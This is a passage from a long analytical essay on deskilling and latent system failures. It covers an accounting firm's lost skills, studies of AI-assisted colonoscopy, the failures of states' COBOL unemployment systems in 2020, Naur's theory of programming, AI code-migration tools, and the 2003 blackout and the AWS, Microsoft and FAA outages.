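None of this might have mattered if AccComp had kept the program. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues wondered in 2018 what such skills are worth if accounting is going to be automated anyway, and John told them that margins in outsourced accounting were too thin for so much manual work. On this view, the firm's mistake was a badly planned software change, and the loss of skill was ordinary specialisation, since the software's maker now had the expertise.

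AccComp's clients were paying for accountants who took responsibility for the figures, but for seven years those accountants couldn't have told a wrong figure from a right one in the difficult cases. The clients were still relying on a check that had mostly stopped happening, though this did no harm during that time because FAMSyst seems never to have produced a serious error.

### How far one firm's experience goes

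A single case is enough to prove that something can happen. Trained professionals at a well-regarded firm lost a skill that they were supposed to have, and neither they nor their managers knew until the tool was gone. The testimony is fairly credible, because accountants have little to gain from telling a researcher that they can't do their job. (They did miss the software, which may have coloured their descriptions of life without it.)

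We can't tell from this case how common this is or how quickly it happens. Nobody measured the accountants' skills before, during or after the FAMSyst years. The researchers relied on the memories of 16 people, only four of whom had lost skills themselves. The diagram also contains no numbers, so nobody can use it to predict when a firm will get into trouble.

The researchers also discussed their model with two people at each of two other accounting companies. All four found it relevant and said the subject had already come up among their colleagues. Their agreement is mildly encouraging, but it shows mainly that the model makes sense to accountants, because the researchers had picked them partly for their interest in skill erosion and had sent them a summary of the model beforehand. The 2018 paper proposes a better test, which would compare firms that still use the same software with similar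 firms that used it and then dropped it.

### Polish endoscopists without their AI

Medicine can supply the measurements that the accounting case lacks. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later.

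*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. As part of a trial, the system switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The researchers compared those unassisted examinations with ones from the three months before the AI was introduced, excluding the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after that point.

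| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were comparable, doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more people per 1,000. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

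The patients were not quite comparable, though. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%. Older people and men have more adenomas, so the first change would lower the detection rate and the second would raise it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for both. A bigger worry is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity for people on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and people from a waiting list may differ in ways that nobody recorded. The researchers didn't know why 37% of all patients had come.

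The AI-assisted examinations make this harder to dismiss. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth. But in this study, doctors using it found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors' own performance had dropped, and that the AI made up for only part of the drop. If so, randomised trials may exaggerate the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors it has already made worse. But the detection rates with and without AI would also both have been low if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas.

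Other results in the study are also hard to interpret. The decline was 15 points among the five female endoscopists and 3 among the 14 men. It was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, which might just have been high that autumn by chance. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per examination didn't change.

Even if the decline is real, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. When the researchers consider whether something other than AI changed the doctors, they argue that the skills of such experienced people are unlikely to change much in a few months. That argument applies equally to skills lost because of AI. They guess that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, which sounds more like complacency than lost skill. An experiment they cite found that people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI marked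 the growths. A doctor who has started waiting for the marker to appear might recover much faster than an accountant who has never learned the tax rules.

### Later results

A Japanese study, by contrast, found that doctors' detection of adenomas without AI didn't decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one centre for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms. They matched 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to the same number without, done by 53 endoscopists according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand improved, and the weaker ones stayed about the same.

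An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring, while noting that it comes from a single centre and that developers of the AI were on the research team. (The editorial also attributes the Polish decline especially to less experienced endoscopists, which can't be right given who took part.)

Henry and East (2026) were less reassured. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, they pointed out that the Japanese doctors had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, and suggested that the AI might distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group answered that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference. They thought unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely cause. That is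 plausible, but differences big enough to nearly double the number of cancers could also hide a modest decline in skill.

The remaining evidence is thin. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, mentions a prospective trial that found neither improvement nor deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. For now, it seems that a few months of part-time AI use may make some doctors less careful when they work without it, and that nobody has shown a lasting loss of skill.

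None of these studies comes close to testing what happened at AccComp, where accountants went seven years with almost no manual practice. The Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI, and the Japanese doctors also worked both with and without it throughout. A null result among doctors who kept practising is therefore weak evidence about people who stopped.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the Polish study's title, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". If AI reliably spots growths, doctors can pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about what they find. The letter's authors consider this unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need if the AI is missing or wrong. The Polish researchers replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that proper trials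 should come next.

The letter also recommends that hospitals schedule regular periods with the AI off and separately record detection rates with and without it. This would reveal a hidden loss of skill while staff could still fall back on the tool. An accounting firm could similarly have its staff work out one client's assets by hand each year and compare the result with the software's, but it would have to pay for those hours out of the thin margins John complained about.

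## Unemployment benefit systems that outlived the people who knew them

AccComp's accountants could recover their lost calculations partly because the company that made their software still existed. Several American states had less help in spring 2020, when they urgently needed to change decades-old unemployment benefit software. Many of the people who knew that software had retired.

Unemployment insurance pays laid-off workers part of their former wages for a limited number of weeks. Each state runs its own scheme. Before the pandemic, Florida paid at most $275 a week for 12 weeks, and New Jersey paid up to $713 a week for 26 weeks. A state's computers check that a claimant earned enough in insured work during a set earlier period, work out the weekly amount and issue the payment. Staff deal with the claims the computers reject.

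Every state once ran its unemployment benefit system in COBOL, a programming language for business records that dates from 1959. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, reports that by 2020, 22 states had moved to newer languages and 28 had not. Even this count was hard to establish. A survey by The Verge, described in SF Magazine's *COBOL the Everlasting Software*, had found at least 12 states using COBOL. Navarrete compiled the full list from emails to officials, news articles, a freedom of information request and, for one state, a job advertisement listing COBOL skills.

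### Spring 2020

The federal government declared an emergency on 13 March 2020. In the week ending 21 March, new unemployment claims passed the previous weekly record of 695,000, and they stayed above it for the rest of the year. New Jersey's claims rose by 1,600%, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Jersey Pleas for COBOL Coders for 40-Year-Old Mainframes Amid Coronavirus Crunch*. In early April, Governor Phil Murphy asked at a press conference for volunteers who knew COBOL. "Literally, we have systems that are 40-plus-years-old," he said, according to Communications of the ACM's *COBOL Programmers are Back In Demand. Seriously*.

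Programmers did offer to help. The head of a company that finds work for experienced COBOL programmers told AARP, the American association for older people, that they had visited its website in large numbers. Some came out of retirement, though not enough. RAND, a research organisation, has proposed setting up a reserve of critical workers in advance. But a volunteer who knew COBOL could read New Jersey's program without knowing why its original programmers had built it that way.

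The most visible failures occurred when people tried to file claims. Benefit websites crashed, and people who couldn't file online overwhelmed the call centres. Kentucky opened temporary offices to process claims in person.

In 2020 Congress passed the CARES Act, which added $600 a week to every benefit, extended benefits by 13 weeks, and created a programme for self-employed and gig workers, whom the ordinary rules excluded. Wisconsin had to add these changes to a system of about 8.6 million lines of code that programmers had been patching and extending for 50 years. The system normally rejected between 50,000 and 100,000 claims a year, but that year it rejected over 250,000. The unit that sorted out rejected claims grew from 16 people to 140, and in June the state was still processing claims from March.

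The old systems also affected the law. An adviser to the Speaker of the House told Navarrete that many policymakers would have preferred to replace a larger share of each worker's lost wages, but that reprogramming the state systems to do so would have taken too long. A flat $600 a week was easier. If a worker had earned $500 a week and her state replaced half of it, raising the replacement rate to 100% would have given her $500, whereas the flat supplement gave her $850. More than half of recipients received more than their old pay.

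### What the delays cost

Navarrete tried to measure the harm by comparing credit and debit card spending in the 28 COBOL states with spending in the other 22. Navarrete subtracted each state's usual level of spending and each day's nationwide change, then checked whether spending fell further in the COBOL states after the emergency began. The comparison is fair only if spending in the two groups would otherwise have moved together, so Navarrete added adjustments one after another.

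| Adjustment added | Extra fall in card spending in COBOL states, March to December 2020 |
|---|---|
| None beyond state and day | 4.1 percentage points |
| Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote | 2.8 |
| Covid cases and deaths | 2.8 |
| Five state characteristics, such as poverty and education | 2.6 |
| Unemployment rate | 2.4 |

The vote share matters because COBOL states leaned Democratic, and people there were more cautious about Covid and stayed at home more. Navarrete prefers the 2.8-point estimate. Applied only to April through July, that estimate implies at least $40 billion in lost output. Replacing the old systems would have cost far less. Wisconsin later signed a modernisation contract worth up to $16.5 million, and 28 contracts at that price would cost $462 million if none ran over budget.

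Some of the details support a causal reading. The gap opened in early April, just after the surge in claims. The richest quarter of consumers, who were least likely to lose their jobs, showed no clear effect. Other federal aid was about the same in both groups of states. And Gelman, Orlando and Patki found in *The Impact of Government Transfer Payment Frequency on Consumption* that people waiting for delayed unemployment benefits cut their spending by about half of the missing income.

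The size of the effect is harder to believe. In COBOL states, the share of claims that took more than 70 days to pay rose only 2.1 percentage points more than elsewhere. Navarrete cites earlier research estimating that the entire $600 supplement raised total spending by 2.7%. (Cards account for only about half of spending, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.) Delays in filing, which the official data miss, people who gave up on claiming, and knock-on effects on local businesses may explain part of the difference. But adjusting for vote share, a crude measure of how cautious people were, removed almost a third of the original gap, and a better measure might have removed more.

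### Was COBOL to blame?

The historian Mar Hicks argued in the 2020 essay *Built to Last* that COBOL was mostly not to blame for the failures of state unemployment systems. In Hicks's account, the old code often worked, while newer web front ends and years of neglected maintenance caused failures, and blaming the language let the people who had cut the budgets avoid blame themselves. Hackaday's *COBOL Isn't the Issue* (2020) also dismissed this explanation, pointing out that people had complained about the same shortage of programmers around 2000.

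Navarrete's data support much of this. Before the pandemic, COBOL states had a smaller share of very late payments than the modernised states. Afterwards, payments in both groups became much slower. Fewer than 2.5% of claims took more than 70 days in any month before the emergency, but the average was 18.7% from June to December 2020. That rise is much larger than the 2.1-point difference between the groups, so most of the delay would have happened even if every state had abandoned COBOL. The study also uses "COBOL" as a label for an old system as a whole, which might include a clumsy website that doesn't work on phones. Navarrete says that the language can't definitively be given all the blame, and suggests states might start with cheaper repairs, such as making it easier to reset a password.

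But a better website wouldn't have added gig workers to Wisconsin's eligibility rules. Somebody had to change the old programs, and decades of paying ordinary claims well hadn't made them any easier to change. Hicks's complaint about maintenance is also close to a complaint about lost understanding, because a state that stops paying for maintenance also stops training the people it will need in an emergency.

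### How a program can run after its theory has died

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur had explained 35 years earlier how a program can work well and still be nearly impossible to change. Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a *theory*, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with such a theory can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

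A programmer who has the theory of a benefit program can explain how each part of the code corresponds to something in the world, such as a law or an employer's habits, and why it is written as it is. When the law changes, she can see which existing part of the program the new rule most resembles, and so where it belongs. Naur thought no document could fully convey this knowledge, because people recognise similar situations as they recognise faces, without being able to write down the criteria.

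His main evidence was a story about two groups of programmers. Group A had written a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. Group B wanted to extend it, and group A gave them the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice. In several major cases, group B still proposed clumsy additions that ignored features the documentation discussed at length. Group A saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, its original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

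This is an anecdote, and Naur offers only one other. But group B was motivated and had plenty of documentation, so its case is fairly hard to reconcile with the view that better documentation is the remedy.

Naur says that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. That describes the benefit systems of 2020 quite well, although "dying" may be more accurate than "dead", since states still had some staff and could reach some who had retired.

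In an invented example, a state's unemployment benefit software holds the first payment for 14 days if the claimant's last employer has a code beginning with 88. A programmer added the rule in 1983 with the comment "per Ruth". Ruth has retired. In March 2020 the state orders its benefit office to pay every approved claim at once, and a new maintainer finds the rule. She can think of several possible reasons for it.

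| Possible reason for the 14-day hold | What she should do |
|---|---|
| The 88 codes belonged to canneries that posted their wage records two weeks late | Delete the rule, because employers now file electronically |
| Another program looks for duplicate claims on day 10 | Move that check earlier, then delete the rule |
| A court settlement gave these employers two weeks to object | Ask a lawyer before touching anything |

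The code would be identical in all three cases. She can test whether deleting the rule speeds up payments, but no test can tell her whether the delay is needed. If she deletes it and the second reason was correct, the state starts paying people twice. If she keeps it and the first was correct, thousands of people wait two weeks unnecessarily. With so many claims arriving, she will probably leave the rule alone and write an exception somewhere else, which the next maintainer will have to figure out.

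Naur considered it "strictly impossible" to revive a dead program from its documentation alone. He advised discarding the code and letting a new team solve the problem, which he thought would cost no more. That may be good advice for a compiler, but it is much less convincing for 8.6 million lines of code containing half a century of benefit law, because the old code may be the only complete record of what the state actually does.

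The same problem exists outside software. The factory that made Fogbank, a secret material in some American nuclear warheads, shut down production around 1989. When the government needed more in the 2000s, it had kept few records of the process and most of the experienced staff had left. Engineers rebuilt the process but couldn't reliably make good material. According to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, they eventually discovered that an original ingredient had contained an impurity that Fogbank needed, and that modern purification was removing it. The original workers hadn't known about the impurity, so they couldn't have recorded it.

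### Old systems in 2025 and 2026

Federal agencies also rely on old systems, as state benefit offices do. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies which old systems they most needed to replace, and picked the 11 worst from a list of 69. According to GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), the 11 are 23 to 60 years old. Eight use outdated programming languages, seven have known security weaknesses, and four run on unsupported hardware or software. Two belong to the Treasury and are 59 and 51 years old. Both use COBOL and assembly language, which is close to the machine's instructions, and fewer and fewer people can maintain either.

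Agencies have been slow to replace these systems. GAO named ten critical systems in 2019, and agencies had finished replacing three of them by February 2025. Four of the ten are also on the new list. Only three of the 11 systems on that list have complete modernisation plans, and the oldest, a 60-year-old Defense Department system, has no plan. GAO asked Congress to consider requiring such plans, but Congress had not acted by February 2026. By GAO's criteria, a complete plan needs only milestones, a description of the work and a decision about what happens to the old system, so an agency could produce one without finding out who still understands that system.

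Money is part of the problem. The US federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80% of it on running and maintaining existing systems. A central fund for modernisation had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects by June 2025, according to GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026). Eleven projects had saved a total of $13.5 million so far, though 24 are expected to save a combined $1.06 billion.

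### AI that reads and translates old code

AI companies say they can now do this work much more cheaply. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) argues that modernisation stalled because understanding old code cost more than rewriting it, and that AI reverses this. IBM, which sells the mainframe computers that much COBOL runs on, saw its shares fall 13.2% after the announcement. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline cost-prohibitive COBOL modernization* reports both the fall and IBM's reply that moving the code doesn't reproduce decades of integration between software and hardware. Both companies have a commercial interest in their claims, but both claims could be true.

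The translation itself is going well. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, reports that OpenAI's newest models mostly pass the company's COBOL tests, but considers translation only half the challenge. The other half is preserving the business rules, the exact arithmetic and the way the system behaves in use. *Code Migration* (Vals AI, 2026) reports that the best model scored about 70% in October 2026 on a broader test of rewriting working programs in another language. In *COBOL-Coder* (2026), experienced COBOL developers found a specialised model useful for migration, but still wanted human oversight and knowledge of the surrounding system.

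A faithful translation of the invented benefit program would still hold payments for employers whose codes begin with 88. To restore understanding, a tool would also have to recover the reason for the rule.

Some tools attempt something close to this. *From Code to Requirements* (Agrawal, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the IT services company Cognizant uses to write down the business rules of undocumented software. Conventional analysis programs find every condition and threshold in the code, and a language model puts each one into plain English. Other AI agents compare the results with tests, configuration files, documents and old support tickets, and a person reviews any conflicts the agents can't resolve. Not counting human review, a typical component takes under nine minutes and costs under seven cents, compared with an estimated 117 hours by hand. *AgentModernize*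 (2026) presents a similar method that also infers unstated rules from patterns in the code and labels each rule with a confidence level.

This would help the maintainer in March 2020 a great deal. She could have a readable list of rules within a day, and if a support ticket ever mentioned the canneries, the tool might find it. But if only Ruth knew the reason for the rule, any explanation it gave would be a guess. The tool might even make the rule look better founded than it is, because Agrawal and colleagues' system treats tests as the truth when sources conflict. If someone in 1995 had written a test to check that the program holds these payments for 14 days, the system could list the hold as a confirmed requirement.

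*Knowledge as Code* (2026) rejects Naur's view outright. It argues that AI coding agents remember nothing between sessions, so a program's theory must be kept outside people's heads, mainly in the code, where people and machines can inspect and run it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) instead follows the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who thought that well-written prose alongside the code could convey the theory. Both papers make Naur's "strictly impossible" look too strong, since a model can read far more of the surviving material than any new team could. They are also good arguments for writing reasons down from now on, though neither approach can recover a reason that nobody recorded in 1983.

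AI assistants may also help people change unfamiliar code without helping them understand it. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application, first without the AI assistant GitHub Copilot and then with it. With Copilot they worked faster and passed more tests, but did no better on questions about how the application worked, even though they had already spent half an hour in the same code. After writing some code, the students who understood more went back to look at the code 4.7 times as often as the others. In another small study, *ChatGPT* (2026), ten developers changed unfamiliar code, half of them with AI. Whether or not they had AI, all those who understood the system well succeeded and all those who understood it poorly failed.

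These studies are too small and short to show much about professional maintainers, and AI has improved so quickly that the developers in the second study may now be able to get by with less understanding. But the studies suggest that access to an explanation isn't enough, as AccComp found with its software's help function. For now, AI can quickly and cheaply recover *what* an old program does, but it can recover *why* only where evidence survives. A maintainer gains that understanding only if she spends time working with what the tool finds.

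Agencies may be tempted not to spend that time. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (Froimovich, Gal and colleagues, 2025) describes how IBM checks AI translations automatically, partly with another language model as the judge, which reduces the need for manual review. But reviewing some of the code by hand may be a maintainer's best chance to learn the new program. The Social Security Administration, which pays America's state pensions, plans to use AI to help upgrade its COBOL in about three years for $1 billion, according to a source in Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI's Help* (2025). If AI does most of the translating and checking, the agency could get a program that is written in a language many more people can read but still contains its own versions of the 88 rule, which nobody on the staff has ever had to ask about.

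## Network failures of 2003, 2025 and 2026 that surprised their operators

Many of the people who wrote American states' benefit software were gone by the time the states needed to change it. But networks also fail in ways that surprise engineers who built them recently and work on them every day. This happened to an Ohio electric utility in 2003, to Amazon in 2025, and to Microsoft and the American air traffic system on consecutive days in November 2026.

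The first three failures involved a *latent defect*, a fault that has no effect until particular conditions coincide. All four spread by a *cascade*, in which each failing part overloads the next or gives it false information.

### The utility that didn't know its alarms had stopped

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power. Some waited four days to get it back. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio.

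A computer system in FirstEnergy's control room collected measurements from power lines and plants. Nobody can watch so many readings at once, so an alarm program told the operators when a line shut off or a voltage left its normal range. At 14:14 that program got stuck on one event, new data piled up behind it, and the alarms stopped. This was Bainbridge's problem of the broken alarm. FirstEnergy could have set up a second alarm to report that the first had failed, but it hadn't.

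| Time (Eastern) | In the computers | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program gets stuck. | |
| 14:32 | | A neighbouring utility phones about a line that shut off and reconnected. FirstEnergy has no record of it. |
| 14:41 | The main alarm server fails, and its programs move to a backup. | |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too. | |
| 15:05 | | A first major line touches a tree and shuts off. |
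| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server. The alarm program is still stuck. | |
| 15:32 | | A second line touches a tree. |
| 15:41 | | A third line touches a tree. |
| 15:42 | A control room operator tells the computer staff that the alarms aren't working. | |
| 16:06 | | Another large line shuts off. Within about six minutes the north-eastern grid has broken into pieces. |

Unlike Visa's in 2018, FirstEnergy's backup did take over, but it received the alarm program in its stuck state and lasted 13 minutes.

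The computer staff knew the servers had failed, because the system paged them automatically, but they didn't tell the control room. After the restart at 15:08, their diagnostics showed that every program was running. That included the alarm program, which was running but useless, as they would have learned if they had asked an operator. The operators kept getting calls about lines that seemed to have failed, but they didn't know about the servers. If the computer staff had called the control room at 14:54, the operators would have had 11 minutes' warning before the first line failed.

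The operators had other clues. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59. Pens on the paper charts drew flat lines, and there is no sign that anyone noticed. When the neighbouring utility called, the operator dismissed its information as wrong or irrelevant because his own system showed nothing. FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms as good news, but it was misleading, like the stall warning on flight 447 that went quiet when the stall got worse.

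Power lines sag as they heat up, and these three failed because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall underneath. The lines were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency limits, so none was overloaded. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Just before 15:05, the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures, including the loss of the first line. Once that line failed, the grid no longer had this margin, and industry rules required the operators to restore it within 30 minutes. The second line failed 26 minutes after the first. Even with working alarms, the operators would have had to hurry. They still had another half hour to relieve the lines by deliberately cutting off some customers, but they didn't do so because they thought everything was fine.

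FirstEnergy's computers went on sending correct data to its neighbours and to MISO, which coordinated the region's grid. But when the first line failed, MISO's software showed a change in some switches without linking it to the line. MISO's staff learned that the line had failed when they read the log that evening, after the blackout.

The bug was in a program of four million lines, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). Engineers at GE, which made the software, later traced it to a *race condition*, a fault that appears only when two processes act in a certain order. FirstEnergy had seen the alarm program fail before, but never in this way.

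The task force nevertheless put most of the blame on the company, partly because it had never properly studied the weaknesses of its grid around Cleveland and Akron. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the industry's reliability body, NERC, attributes the blackout to decisions by people and organisations, and remarks that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose". That seems right about prevention, though the trees are still part of explaining what physically happened. If they had been trimmed, those three lines would have stayed up whether or not the alarms worked.

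### An empty record at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and software to other organisations. On 19 and 20 October 2025, its services in Northern Virginia failed in various ways for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains the causes in unusual detail.

The trouble began in DNS, the internet's directory, where programs look up a service's name to get the numerical addresses of the machines that provide it. DynamoDB, a database that many AWS customers and other AWS services depend on, has hundreds of thousands of DNS records. They change constantly as machines join, fail or fill up, so AWS automated the updates and split the work between two kinds of program. A *planner* monitors the machines and regularly writes a plan listing which machines each name should lead to and how much traffic each machine should get. Three *enactors*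 then put the plans into the directory. They work independently in separate groups of data centres, so that if one fails the others carry on.

Before an enactor starts on a plan, it checks that the plan is newer than the one in force. It then works through the list of names without checking again. This is normally quick, but that night one enactor was unusually slow. The sequence below shows what happened, using invented plan numbers.

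| Step | Slow enactor | Fast enactor | DynamoDB's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99, then gets delayed | | Plan 99 |
| 2 | Still working through the list | Applies plan 140 to every name | Plan 140 |
| 3 | Reaches DynamoDB's main name and writes plan 100 over plan 140 | Starts deleting plans much older than 140 | Plan 100 |
| 4 | | Deletes plan 100 | Empty |

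Both enactors did what their designers intended. The slow one had checked its plan, but the check was out of date by the time it applied the plan. The fast one was deleting old plans, which is sensible unless one of them has just come into use. This left a directory entry with no addresses, so nothing could make a new connection to DynamoDB in the region through its main address.

The automation couldn't repair the record because deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state, in which no enactor could apply any plan. Engineers identified the DNS problem in 50 minutes and restored the records by hand at 2:25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after the failure began.

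Other services had been failing while DynamoDB was down, and some of them couldn't restart on their own. The service that rents out virtual servers keeps a *lease* on each physical machine. It has to renew each lease every few minutes, and the renewal depends on DynamoDB, so the leases slowly expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the management system tried to renew them all. There were so many that renewals timed out before they finished and went back into the queue, making it longer.

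AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers tried several remedies, and at 4:14 they began limiting incoming work and restarting the management machines to empty their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28, but a backlog of network settings still had to be sent out, so new servers started without a working connection. Automatic health checks therefore reported working equipment as broken, removed it from service, put it back when the next check succeeded, and removed it again. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic removal, which fixed the connection errors.

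Two smaller failures involved a safeguard and a dependency that nobody had fully thought through. AWS's support centre moved to another region as planned. It was set up to bypass an account system if that system stopped responding, but the system returned invalid answers instead, and the centre locked out legitimate customers. A defect made Redshift, a data analysis service, look up user groups in Virginia, so some users couldn't run queries in any region.

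AWS's engineers understood their systems far better than FirstEnergy's operators did theirs. They found the cause quickly and wrote a clear account of it. But they needed almost 12 more hours to clear up the consequences after the original fault was gone, because their network had entered a state they had never had to recover it from. AWS then disabled the planner and enactors worldwide until it could fix them, so somebody presumably had to keep the records current in another way.

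### Three ordinary conditions at Microsoft

Users of Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, connect to it through a layer of gateway servers. In July 2026 Microsoft updated these servers to fix an earlier problem. Under heavy load, the update could make many tasks wait for the same locked resource until the server ran out of processing power and memory. This is more likely on machines with many processor cores. According to Microsoft's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the load tests had used weaker hardware. Microsoft released the update gradually over several weeks and saw nothing wrong. Gradual release is a good way to catch defects that show up quickly, but this one appeared only under heavy load, and the update ran worldwide for more than three months before it caused the outage.

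The busy day was 12 November. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that exposed the defect: some gateway servers were out of use for planned maintenance, traffic from the chat service Teams had moved onto the same gateway, and North America was at its daily peak. Microsoft considers even the combination normal. (The preliminary report had blamed "an unrelated issue" for the missing servers, nearly 14% of capacity. Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, also reports an executive's earlier list of "three main factors", which counted the defect as one of them.)

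Three conditions can combine to cause harm even if each is harmless alone. Suppose 100 servers are each built to handle 120 units of traffic, but a hidden defect makes a server freeze when its traffic exceeds 80 units.

| Situation | Total traffic | Servers working | Traffic per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hours | 6,000 | 100 | 60 |
| 14 servers are out of use | 6,000 | 86 | 70 |
| Teams moves over | 6,600 | 86 | 77 |
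| The American peak arrives | 7,000 | 86 | 81 |
| Ten servers have seized up | 7,000 | 76 | 92 |
| 66 servers have seized up | 7,000 | 20 | 350 |

If any one of the three conditions is absent, the load stays at or below 77 units per server. Without the defect, even 81 units would be harmless. Once servers start to fail, the network automatically sends their traffic to the healthy ones, as it should, and this pushes them over the limit too.

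The example also shows why restarting servers doesn't help. A single restarted server joins 20 others, receives 333 units and seizes up immediately. Even all 86 available servers would be too few, because carrying 7,000 units at no more than 80 each takes 88. The engineers have to reduce the traffic, find more servers or remove the defect.

The real network behaved similarly. More than 80% of the gateway servers stopped responding in under two hours. The barriers meant to confine a failure to one region didn't work. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that Teams could move to Microsoft's second gateway system but Exchange Online could not, "for scale reasons".

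Teams had moved onto the gateway about 15 hours before the main failure. There was a warning during that period, when, according to Information Age, isolated servers began to fail in some regions. After the main failure started, the engineers took about three hours to work out that overall traffic hadn't risen. Each surviving server was overloaded, and an overloaded server shows the same symptoms whether there are too many users or too few servers.

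Microsoft's engineers couldn't use their usual methods for undoing a change, because those are meant for recent changes and this one was months old. Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026) adds that Microsoft hadn't designed its automated recovery for such a broad failure. Engineers had to write a new update that returned the code to its earlier behaviour. They began releasing it 15 hours after the outage started and brought servers back in batches, first in Asia and then in Europe. Users were affected for almost 24 hours, and Microsoft waited another 12 before declaring the incident resolved, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

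### A router in Arkansas

About four hours after Microsoft's service recovered, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, ordered every airport in the country to hold departures. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* puts the technical problem at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November and describes the order as a precaution.

The trouble involved a router in the small city of El Dorado, Arkansas, and a flood of messages that made signals unstable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that guide aircraft between airports. The first official statements disagreed on how far it had spread. NPR's *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (2026) reports that the FAA referred to communication problems at "multiple" centres, while Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy referred to "all" of them.

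The head of the FAA expressed surprise that one router could have such an effect. That is understandable, since the FAA has 22 centres partly so that the failure of one won't stop the rest. But his surprise is weak evidence about what the engineers knew. The FAA relies on contractors for much of its communications network, and the head of an agency can be surprised by something that a network technician has worried about for years. The public facts don't show whether nobody had recognised the design weakness, which would make the failure more like Amazon's, or somebody had recognised it and not passed it on, which would make it more like FirstEnergy's.

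The ground stop was a sensible response because an aircraft can wait at the gate for hours, but once in the air it needs a controller who can talk to it. Stopping departures reduced the number of aircraft that depended on the faulty network and gave the FAA time to understand the fault.

### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation for failures like these in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought that serious accidents are inevitable in the long run in systems that combine two properties.

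The first is *complex interactions*. In a simple production line, a fault at one step affects the next step, and everyone can see why. In a system with complex interactions, a part can affect seemingly unrelated parts, perhaps because they share a power supply or a database. Operators then face combinations of events that no designer imagined and that they can't interpret at the time.

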